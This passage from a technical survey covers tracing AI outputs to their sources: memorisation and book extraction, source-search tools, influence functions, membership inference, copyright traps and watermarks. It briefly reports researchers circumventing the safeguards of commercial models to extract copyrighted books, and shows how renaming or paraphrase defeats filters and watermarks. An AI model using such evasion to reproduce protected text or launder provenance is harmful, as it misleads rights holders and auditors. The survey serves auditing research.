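With a threshold of 75%, the test would still link the output to its source. BLEU, a near-match measure developed for machine translation, is stricter. It combines the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word runs that match, and it gives this pair only 0.48. Neither measure helps with a full paraphrase, and the version in which officials shut a river crossing scores zero on both.

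In 2022 this weakness affected a filter already in use in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The optional filter blocked suggestions that matched 150 or more characters of public code, ignoring spaces, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues found in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that the filter blocked a famous function from the game Quake but let it through with its variables renamed. Some of Copilot's suggestions also passed without deliberate disguise because they differed from the original in capital letters, spacing or small errors.

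Ippolito and colleagues then built a stricter filter and tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. Whenever the model was about to complete a run of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in that data, the filter made it choose a different token. This usually made the output much less similar to the training text, but in some cases the model changed only about one token in ten and reproduced the rest. A 50-token passage with every tenth token replaced shares no run of ten tokens with the original, but its BLEU score against the original is still about 0.76.

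Ippolito and colleagues treated a BLEU score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. By that standard, models without a filter had memorised up to twice as many passages as an exact-match test found. They caution that the looser standard may include passages a person would not consider copies.

### Extracting whole books

Cooper and colleagues applied their test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. Most of the models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only that novel's first few words, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

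Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used a related Llama model to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. They could also extract more of the text of popular books, which probably occur many times in the training data.

Commercial models have safeguards against this kind of output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers circumvented their safeguards.

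The researchers needed a test that would tolerate occasional changes but ignore coincidences. They joined matching runs of words that were separated by small gaps, and discarded any joined block with fewer than 100 matching words. The bridge sentence would be too short to count, but a long passage with every fifth word replaced should still pass. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

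| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

These figures are not a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised much more than 4%. Harry Potter was an extreme case, as most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current safeguards work.

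Ahmed and colleagues did not know what was in the models' training data, so they also tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models were trained. None of the four models could continue its opening. This supports the view that long matches come from memory rather than skilful guessing. A successful extraction therefore also shows that a text was in the training data, which is what membership inference is meant to determine.

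The 100-word minimum makes false matches very unlikely, but it excludes any retelling. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene in which the young knight Ser Waymar faces pale enemies in the snow and is killed by their swords. The novel contains the same scene, but no block of the output matched its wording closely enough, so GPT-4.1 scored 0% for this book. A reader who knew the novel would have no doubt that the scene came from it, directly or indirectly, but the model could have learned the plot from summaries and fan sites as well as from the novel.

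### What a model can reproduce and where an output came from

Extraction shows that a model can reproduce a text, but a provenance audit usually has to show that a particular output came from that text.

Suppose a researcher gives a model the first two lines of Ana's `mean_positive` and the model completes the function exactly. This shows that the model memorised Ana's code, but not where the compact `avg_gains` came from. The model might have adapted it from memory, composed it from general knowledge of Python, or rewritten code that the user had pasted into the prompt. In the original example the user had pasted the code, but an extraction test would give the same result if they hadn't.

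A model may have been trained on a text even if an auditor cannot extract it. A safeguard may have blocked the attempt, or the model may have retained the content without the wording, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done with *A Game of Thrones*.

There is almost no gap between the two claims if the disputed output contains a long, distinctive match. If the output repeats 100 words of a novel and the prompt did not include them, memorization is the only plausible explanation. The auditor still may not be able to tell which copy the model learned from, because a famous passage can appear in the training data as part of a book, a review and a collection of quotations. The more of the passage the model rewords, the less evidence the auditor has to connect the output to any of these copies.

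### How courts have treated altered copies

In Germany, a model's ability to reproduce a text can be enough for infringement. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025. Ahmed and colleagues report that the court held that both the lyrics in the outputs and the memorised lyrics inside the model can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal when they published in January 2026.

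The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. Both formats discard some detail, but people still recognise the picture or song. According to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*, the court prohibited outputs that closely imitate six German songs, so an output can break the order without matching a song exactly. The Freelance adds that the ruling contradicts a British one in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, so European courts disagree on whether a model contains copies of what it has memorised.

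In the United States, the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* relied on a law against removing authorship information from copies. One disputed question was whether this law covers only identical copies, which would exclude code that a model had renamed or restructured. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code, and gave examples they called "essentially verbatim".

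Miller's reason for affirming the dismissal was that Copilot's outputs never contained this information. That reason applies equally to exact and altered copies, so better evidence of similarity would not have saved the claim.

Such evidence could still matter for the programmers' two breach-of-contract claims, which were not part of this appeal. Miller explains that many open-source licences require any copy or derivative of the code to carry the author's name. A derivative need not be identical to its source, so the parties to such a licence could dispute whether a rewritten function derives from the programmer's code.

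### Tools that search for a source

Extraction starts from a known text and tests a model. An auditor with a suspicious output often needs to start from that output and search for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data. Copilot searches public code for matches to its own suggestions. Gurioli and colleagues built HybridSourceTracker, which searches a collection of code for the likely source of a snippet.

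| | OLMoTrace | Copilot | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | 3.2 billion documents, the full training data of an open model | Public repositories on GitHub | Any indexed collection of code |
| What counts as a match | An exact run of tokens | A match or near match over about 150 characters | No fixed cut-off; it ranks candidates by similarity |
| Who can run it | Anyone, for three OLMo models; for other models, whoever has the training data | Copilot's users | Anyone with the training data |

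OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, too many to read through for every query. Liu and colleagues sort every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the tool looks in the middle of the sorted list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 steps are enough to search the whole list.

For each position in a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the runs made up of the rarest tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten training documents that contain each one. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

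In one example from Liu and colleagues' paper, a model states that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool shows ten training documents with the same words. A user can read them to check the fact but cannot tell which one, if any, was the source. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes a framework that uses *attribution* in another sense, to mean checking whether a cited document supports a statement. A document can pass that check even if the model learned the statement somewhere else.

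Rewording weakens this kind of search quickly. In the altered bridge sentence, OLMoTrace could match at most four words in a row, and a phrase like "cracks in two cables" might occur in many unrelated documents.

**HybridSourceTracker.** Gurioli and colleagues measured the effect of renaming on code. They cut fragments of different lengths from 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the names with random strings, and had each method search for the original. A method scored 1 if it ranked the true source first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The averages, in percent, were:

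| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace's method | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

Exact matching did best on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a changed name. In a longer fragment, each changed name breaks the match into shorter runs that many files share. Winnowing, the method behind MOSS, is less affected by changed names because it compares sets of fingerprints instead of looking for one unbroken run. But searching for fingerprints in billions of files takes too long, so HybridSourceTracker first uses a neural network to pick 100 candidates, then ranks only those by winnowing.

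The gap in the table may be somewhat exaggerated. Gurioli and colleagues describe the fragments for OLMoTrace's method as renamed, but say they renamed only half of those for the other two methods. The renaming was also light. Only words that had more than three letters and occurred more than twice could be replaced, each with a 20% chance. When they raised the chance to 60%, HybridSourceTracker's average across all lengths fell slightly, from 71.8 to 68.6.

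A more serious limitation is that the fragments came straight from the collection, not from a language model. Every fragment therefore had one true source, which was always there for the tool to find. The test does not measure false accusations when the source is missing, the case where detectors failed in Launder-Bench. It also leaves out restructured code.

An auditor could also easily mistake a moderately similar file for the source. Gurioli and colleagues had a language model rate how clearly each fragment derived from the file the tool had found, from 1 (independent) to 5 (clearly derived). For 480-token fragments, true sources averaged 4.9 and wrong files averaged 2.6.

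The tool's usefulness depends on access to the training data. For The Stack v2, the open collection that Gurioli and colleagues used, permanent identifiers link each file to its repository and history, so a match can lead to an author and a licence. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary doesn't include the files an auditor would need to search for a snippet.

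GitHub Copilot's current filter compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of public repositories. If the user chooses to block matches, Copilot hides any suggestion with what GitHub's documentation calls "a match, or a near match". The documentation does not define a near match or give error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much renaming would get copied code past the filter.

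If the user allows matches, Copilot shows the address of each matching file, its licence if known, and in some products the matching code. GitHub reports that matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions. Copilot's coding agent can't block matches, but according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), it highlights them in the session log with a link to the original, which helps only an auditor who has the log.

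The search also does not cover private repositories or code outside GitHub, and the company updates the index only every few months. Copilot does not check suggestions after the user alters them, so a user who accepts one and then renames its variables gets no new warning.

A match is also weak evidence that Copilot learned from the matching file. GitHub suggests testing the feature by asking Copilot for FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. In one of GitHub's example logs, the result matches two files, one under the GPL and one with no licence that Copilot could identify. So many people have written FizzBuzz that Copilot need not have learned it from either file. The index lists public code and does not record which files were in the model's training data.

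### Estimating the influence of a training text

All three tools search for text that resembles the output. Influence-based attribution instead estimates how the output would have changed if a given text had been missing from the training data, which is much closer to what provenance auditors mean by derivation.

The ideal test would train the model twice, once with the text *s* and once without it, and compare the probability of the output *o*:

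influence of *s* on *o* = log *P*(*o*, trained with *s*) − log *P*(*o*, trained without *s*).

If the output had a probability of 2% with Ana's function in the training data and 0.5% without it, her function made that output four times as likely. This would be evidence of derivation even if the output and her function had no words in common. If the probability were 2% in both cases, her function had no effect on it, even if the output looked similar to her code.

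Training a large model again for every suspected source would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence ≈ *g*(*o*) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*s*)

The gradient *g*(*s*) lists how the model's error on the source text changes as each parameter changes, and *g*(*o*) does the same for the output. *H* describes how the total training error curves around the trained model, and corrects for some parameters being easier to shift than others. The score is high when parameter changes that help the model predict the source text also help it produce the output.

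A model with only two parameters illustrates the basic idea if we ignore *H*. If the output's gradient is (1, 2), a text with the gradient (2, 1) scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. A text with the gradient (−2, 1) scores 0, so learning it should have had no effect on the output.

Researchers can check these estimates on small models by removing texts and training again. *TRAK* (2023) presents a faster method of this kind and tests it on the language model mT5. The test uses facts that the model gets right only after further training on a set of short abstracts. The method has to find the abstracts that express each fact.

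This test is useful because the model's new knowledge should come from the abstracts. But the test counts an abstract as correct if it states the fact, whether or not the model learned the fact from it. Success therefore shows that the method can find relevant texts, but is only indirect evidence that it can identify the texts that caused the output. Recalling a fact is also simpler than rewriting a program or an article, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the method can trace laundered work.

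Scale is another obstacle. In 2025 Liu and colleagues considered influence functions too computationally demanding for training data with trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace instead searches the training data for text that matches the output, on the assumption that matching documents are likely to have influenced it.

Repeated texts would make influence hard to measure even with faster computers. If 100 documents contain the same passage, removing any one may change almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero. But if all 100 had been removed, the model might never have produced the passage. An auditor would have to measure the influence of the whole group, which means first finding every copy, including the reworded ones. The auditor would also need the model's parameters and training data, and for most commercial models only the developer has both.

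## Testing whether a text was used in training, with and without planted marks

Extraction recovers only the small share of training text that a model has memorized nearly word for word. Membership inference uses a weaker signal, the tendency of a model to assign a text somewhat higher probability if it was trained on that text, even if it could never reproduce it. Like a successful extraction, a positive result is evidence only of access to the text.

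### How the test scores a text

The usual score is the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the same token probabilities as in the extraction test. If every token gets a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. If every token gets 25%, it is 1.39. The auditor concludes that the text was in the training data if its loss falls below a threshold.

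A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict, so most tests correct for difficulty. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) lists the common corrections. One compares the loss with that of a second model, and another divides it by the text's compressed size. A third, Min-K%, counts only the least likely tokens, such as unusual names, because almost any model can predict the rest.

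In the strongest tests, the auditor trains extra models with and without the text and compares the losses. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor who has only a single deployed model to test can't do this.

### Tests that recognised the date

To measure how well a test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data and some that were not. Few companies publish their training data, so many researchers used texts from before the model's cut-off date as the first group and later texts as the second. The tests appeared to work well. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) cites AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 for two such tests on large models.

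But the two groups also differ in topic, since only the later texts mention later events. *SoK* (2024) examined six of these collections with a classifier that counts words and does not use the model. It found strong differences between the groups in all six, so a membership test could do well on them without detecting whether the model was trained on the texts.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applied tests for whether a text was used in training to Wikipedia articles held back from training and to articles written after 2023. Neither group was in the training data, but the tests still distinguished between them, which means the tests were detecting when the articles were written.

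Narrowing the gap between the groups to one month reduces the problem but does not remove it. According to *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's template. In this comparison, the best membership test identified only 2.5% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 1%. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that an updated version of a popular collection of test texts probably has the same problem.

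*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why the real signal is so weak. Developers train on enormous collections, often going through them only once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts inside it, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

### Adding up many weak signals

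A publisher usually wants to know whether a model was trained on its whole archive rather than a single article. Dataset inference therefore combines the scores of many texts. Suppose that training on a text lowers its loss by 0.05 on average, while losses vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect is too small to detect in one text. But the average over 2,500 texts has a standard deviation of 0.5/√2,500 = 0.01, so the effect is five times as large as the noise.

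Averaging reduces random variation but not a systematic difference. If the archive is older than the comparison texts, a larger sample only makes the false result look more certain. To avoid this, the publisher needs to compare the archive with unpublished texts of the same kind, which few publishers have.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the comparison texts with a model trained on the archive. Generated texts still differ slightly from real ones, so the method uses two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's scores. If the second does better, the gain must come from the scores and not from differences in the writing. The paper reports high confidence with few false positives.

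Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object that even perfectly matched comparison texts may not be enough. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but on none of the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", so the test would wrongly indicate that the novels were in the training data.

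They argue more broadly that to know how often a test wrongly accuses developers, an auditor would have to see how the same model behaves when trained without the text, which would again mean retraining it at prohibitive cost. A low error rate on other models or texts does not establish the error rate for this model and text.

### When the training text is a paraphrase

A developer may also have trained on a reworded version of the text, deliberately or not. Researchers first studied this as a problem for benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reported that models trained on rephrased test questions matched GPT-4, then a leading model, on benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. The rephrased questions evidently kept what the models needed to do well on the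 originals. Searching for shared runs of words did poorly at detecting the rephrased questions, and it also flagged unrelated multiple-choice questions with the same answer choices.

Such rewording can happen without anyone planning it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the public training data of the Olmo models for items that match a benchmark question in meaning. These matches made up a tiny part of the data, but most of the test questions had at least one, and standard filters missed them.

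Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured how rewording affects the tests themselves. They trained copies of a small Llama model on texts from five collections, using either the original wording or a paraphrase. They then played the part of a copyright holder who has only the original, and ran eight membership tests with it. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five collections:

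| Training text | Average of eight tests | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Paraphrase without names, numbers and dates | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 |

The best test compared the model's loss with a second model's and still found a clear signal after ordinary paraphrase. In these experiments, training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. When Ertan and colleagues adjusted the whole model, AUROCs were still 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrase. They argue that this would not be adequate evidence in court, because paraphrase shifts the scores and a judge could not know where to set the threshold.

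When language models graded their answers to questions, the models averaged 52.8 after training on paraphrases, 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 before either kind of training. These gaps are too small to show how much each model learned, but they give no sign that paraphrasing made the texts less useful.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, help explain why paraphrase weakens these tests so much. They planted 100-token passages, along with altered copies, in the training data of four small models and measured how much each copy strengthened the model's memory of the original. A copy with 10 tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced had 13% to 19%. Copies whose replacements preserved the meaning had only a slightly larger effect than copies with random replacements. The models mostly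 remembered the shared tokens, and a thorough paraphrase leaves few of those.

Yin and colleagues tried to detect weaker memorization by training the suspect model further. The auditor gives the model the start of a text and rewards continuations that resemble either the true ending or one of several decoys. The decoys limit how much the extra training teaches the model about the true ending. If the text was in the original training data, the model's continuations should get closer to the true ending than they do for texts that were not.

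On olympiad mathematics problems, this method had an AUROC of 0.705 with the original wording and 0.685 with a paraphrase. The comparison with a second model scored about the same on the original wording (0.703) but only 0.601 on the paraphrase. The researchers had split these problems at random, so dates cannot explain the result.

Their more striking figures, 0.859 and 0.862 for AIME contest problems, are harder to interpret. The training problems dated from 2021 to 2024 and the comparison problems from 2025, so the model might have known the older ones better anyway. The method also requires access to the model's parameters.

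The same method also detected training on another model's output. Yin and colleagues trained a model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, then tested whether the method could distinguish that reasoning from Gemini's on the same questions. It did so with an AUROC of 0.984. But the model trained on nothing else in that stage and may have picked up DeepSeek's general style, so the result is better evidence of which model it learned from than of which texts it trained on.

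An auditor may have even less access and see only text that the suspect model generated. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a test that compares a training text with every generated text and averages its similarity to the closest few. The paper calls this setting much harder but reports that strong membership inference is still possible. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends that a text planted for this purpose begin in an ordinary way and end in an unusual one. If the whole text is strange, the model is unlikely to generate anything like it.

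### From fictitious entries to copyright traps

To catch copyists, mapmakers have long drawn streets and towns that do not exist, and dictionary editors have included invented names. A rival who surveyed the same area would have no reason to draw the same imaginary street. An accidental error can also reveal copying, but the owner of a planted one can document where it came from.

The imaginary street on a rival map shows that the map was copied. A language model may learn from a text without ever repeating the planted passage, so the owner has to measure whether the model assigns that passage an unusually high probability. Meeus and colleagues tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model that another team was training from scratch. They inserted computer-generated passages, which they call copyright traps, into thousands of out-of-copyright books. For comparison, they generated similar passages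 that they did not insert, which avoids the problem with dates.

Ordinary membership tests on the books themselves did little better than guessing. Traps planted 100 times in a book were also undetectable. Only the longest traps, at 100 tokens, gave a usable signal, and only when repeated 1,000 times (AUROC 0.748). Among these, the AUROC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable wording to 0.8 for the least predictable.

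A thousand identical passages are easy to lose, because developers routinely delete repeated text before training. In an earlier experiment, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether the copies have to be identical. They put ten versions of each trap into a book and trained an existing model further on the result:

| Versions of a 100-token trap | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ten identical | 0.90 |
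| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in each altered version | 0.87 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in each altered version | 0.68 |
| One only | 0.59 |

The altered copies reinforced one another because each kept a different part of the original. A trap can therefore leave more of a trace than a single exact copy would, even if almost every copy of it has lost a third of its tokens.

### Why a random mark has a known false positive rate

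An AUROC measures a test's performance over many traps, but a publisher in a dispute needs to know how likely one result is to be a coincidence. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, solve this problem by choosing the mark at random.

Suppose that a publisher lists 1,000 random strings of characters, draws one by lot and hides it in every article on its website. When a new model appears, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. The test statistic is the loss on the string it drew, and the other 999 show what to expect by chance. With made-up numbers:

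| | Loss |
|---|---|
| The published string | 4.5 |
| Average of the other 999 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation of the other 999 | 0.2 |
| Other strings with a loss of 4.5 or less | 5 |

The published string has the sixth-lowest loss, so

*p* = (5 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.6%.

If the developer had not trained on the articles, the publisher's draw could not have affected the model. Each of the 1,000 strings would then have been equally likely to be the published one, whatever the model's preferences among them, so the published string would rank among the lowest six with a probability of six in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that accusing the developer whenever the mark ranks among the lowest *k* of *N* possible marks gives a false positive rate of at most *k*/*N*.

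An ordinary membership test has no such guarantee because the text wasn't chosen at random from equally likely alternatives. The random string also avoids the Harry Potter problem, since nobody discusses it on other websites. The guarantee depends on the string really having been chosen at random, which the publisher should be able to document. It also covers only one test, so a publisher who checks 100 innocent models at the 1% level should expect one false accusation.

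A small *p*-value shows that the developer trained on text containing the mark, but the text may have come from another site that had copied the articles.

Marks work best when many documents contain the same one. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with small models, detection improved quickly as they marked more documents, but little beyond about 200. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes (long strings that look random) that already appeared in its training data in posts from a question-and-answer site. They could reliably detect the hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

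Someone paraphrasing an article has no reason to keep a random string. Two later designs tie the mark more closely to the text. In *Perturb Your Data* (2025), the owner publishes a paraphrase of the text, and the mark is hidden in its wording. The paper reports significant results for every dataset it tested, though each made up less than 0.001% of the training text. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) plant passages about an invented entity and its attributes, like an imaginary town with a mayor and a river. They designed these passages to resemble normal text so that filters would not remove them, and to stay in the model's memory through later training.

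Invented facts are the more likely of the two to survive rewording, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep them. The auditor could ask the model about the town without needing the model's probabilities. If the owner had chosen the town's attributes at random, the ranking argument would also apply to the model's answers.

### Watermarks that pass into the next model

A company that runs a language model can watermark all the text the model generates. In one common method, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" list, say a quarter of the vocabulary, for each new token, and the model slightly favours tokens on that list. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens in a text. Text without the watermark should contain about 25%, and watermarked text should contain more.

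Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a second model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the "green" tokens that the watermark favors. Their test counts the green tokens among *N* tokens that the second model produces or predicts. If that model was not trained on watermarked text, the count follows a binomial distribution with a 25% chance of green for each token.

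Suppose that 27% of the tokens are green. In a sample of 100 tokens, 27 or more would be green by chance about 36% of the time, which is no evidence at all. In a sample of 10,000, the expected number is 2,500 and the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 43.

A count of 2,700 is more than 4.5 standard deviations above the expected count, and chance would produce a count that high less than once in 100,000 times.

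Sander and colleagues had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. With access to the second model's probabilities, they detected the watermark at *p* < 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training text was watermarked, even without knowing which outputs the developer had used. When they could only chat with the model, at least 10% of the training text had to be watermarked.

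The calculation gives a valid false positive rate only if the tester counts each short sequence of tokens once and ignores any that already appeared in the prompt. When Sander and colleagues did not exclude sequences from the prompt in the chat-only test, models with no watermarked training data produced average *p*-values below 10⁻³⁰.

Further training on human text weakened the trace but did not erase it. With 10% of the original training text watermarked, the typical *p*-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Sander and colleagues predict that rephrasing the watermarked text before training would have a similar effect, and that enough data might still reveal the trace.

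Their results show that a watermark can be too weak to detect in one text but still measurable in a model trained on many such texts. A paraphrased passage that escapes detection, as many did in Krishna and colleagues' experiments, may still contain slightly more green tokens than expected by chance, and thousands of such passages could together make a model trained on them more likely to produce green tokens.

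### A watermark in code

Code leaves less room for a watermark because many tokens can't be changed. But programmers still have some choices. In Ana's function, `total = total + v` could stand for 0 and `total += v` for 1, since both do the same thing. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) uses eight such pairs, along with four styles of variable name, to mark a Python file with a 24-bit label that identifies the model that produced the code.

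The evidence for a watermark is that all 24 bits agree with a registered label. A single choice, such as `s += x`, is no evidence, since Chloe also wrote that without any watermark. Choi and colleagues put the chance of a full match in unmarked code at 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. They found no false positives in 1,750 files, which is consistent with that figure, but the sample is far too small to confirm it.

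The scheme encodes each bit in several places where the file is long enough, and it can repair some errors. Reformatting leaves the label intact, and in medium-sized files it survived the renaming of eight variables 97.6% of the time. Choi and colleagues then asked five language models to refactor 250 marked files each:

| Rewriting model | Files that kept the label |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% |
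| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.8% |

Choi and colleagues attribute the last figure, 32.8%, to incomplete rewriting rather than a robust watermark. When they read the files in which the label had survived, they found that GPT-3.5-turbo had often renamed only some of the variables, or changed the structure and kept the old names. All five models are now old, and current ones are unlikely to leave more of the watermark intact.

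Choi and colleagues also prove a limit for every watermark of this kind. If a rewriter's output depends only on what a program does, marked and unmarked versions of the program lead to the same range of outputs, and the label can reappear only by chance. Real models also use the names and structure of the code they rewrite, so the proof does not strictly apply to them, but the four stronger models came close to the limit.

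For a single file, a survival rate of 0.4% means that the watermark is useless. For a large collection it might not be. If someone rewrote 1,000 marked files and each had an independent 0.4% chance of keeping its label, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.996^1,000 = 98%.

One surviving label would be strong evidence, because a chance match is very unlikely even among 1,000 unmarked files. But the 0.4% is only one file out of 250, and GPT-4.1 left no labels in any file. Marking more files does not help if a rewriter removes every trace from all of them.

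## How far any comparison of outputs can go

The limit that Choi and colleagues proved for code watermarks assumes a rewriter whose output depends only on what a program does. Such a rewriter would remove accidental traces of the source along with planted ones. If real rewriters came close to this, no detector that compares outputs could reveal derivation.

### The argument for a limit

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

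1. The auditor sees only the output and a candidate source.
2. A rewriter can change everything in the source that its function or meaning does not fix.
3. Whatever the function or meaning fixes also appears in independent work.
4. A thorough rewrite therefore carries no evidence of its origin.

The task requires a function to divide a total by a count and return zero for an empty result. The model kept those two features of Ana's function and changed the rest. Chloe's function, written independently, also has both.

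Even if all three premises are true, they show only that an independent author *could* have written the rewrite. The conclusion also requires that independent authors write such things as often as the model does. Suppose that 30% of independent programmers would solve Ana's task with a one-line list expression, while a certain model always does. A person might plausibly write any of the model's rewrites, but the model is more than three times as likely as an independent programmer to use the one-line form. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) makes the same distinction for images. A detector can't improve on what the auditor believed beforehand if two ways of producing an image lead to identical distributions of results, but it may be able to if they produce the same results in different proportions.

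In the one-line example, though, the evidence is about the model's habits, not Ana's code. It disappears once the auditor compares the rewrite with independent solutions by the same model.

### The total variation bound

Let *P* be the distribution of works derived from a source, and *Q* the distribution of independent works on the same task. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between *P* and *Q* in the probability of any one set of works. If 30% of derived programs and 20% of independent ones contain a certain constant, and no other property separates the groups better, TV is 0.1. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no possible works in common.

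At a given threshold, a detector flags some set *F* of all possible works. Its true positive rate is the probability of *F* under *P*, and its false positive rate is the probability of *F* under *Q*. By definition, these two probabilities differ by at most TV, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

The bound on AUROC follows from a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. AUROC is the area under the detector's curve. The curve can't rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. Above that line lies a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, which leaves

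AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed that the total variation distance (TV) between AI-written and human text limits how well any detector can tell them apart. The same bound holds for any two groups. With a TV of 0.1, AUROC is at most 0.595, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of derived works. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

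The bound limits average performance, but the same total variation distance (TV) can allow very different detection rates at a low false positive rate. Two cases with a TV of 0.1 show this. In the first, a tenth of all rewrites contain a leftover passage that no independent author would write, and the rest are indistinguishable from independent work. The auditor can catch that tenth with no false positives. In the second, 55% of derived works and 45% of independent ones share some ordinary habit. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor can catch only about 1.2% of derived works.

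In a particular case, the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the work is under *P* than under *Q*. The ratio is 55/45, or about 1.2, for the shared habit, and it has no upper limit for the leftover passage. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that certainty would require a work that is impossible under *Q*, and that few people could defend the claim that a piece of ordinary prose is impossible.

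### What failed detectors imply about the limit

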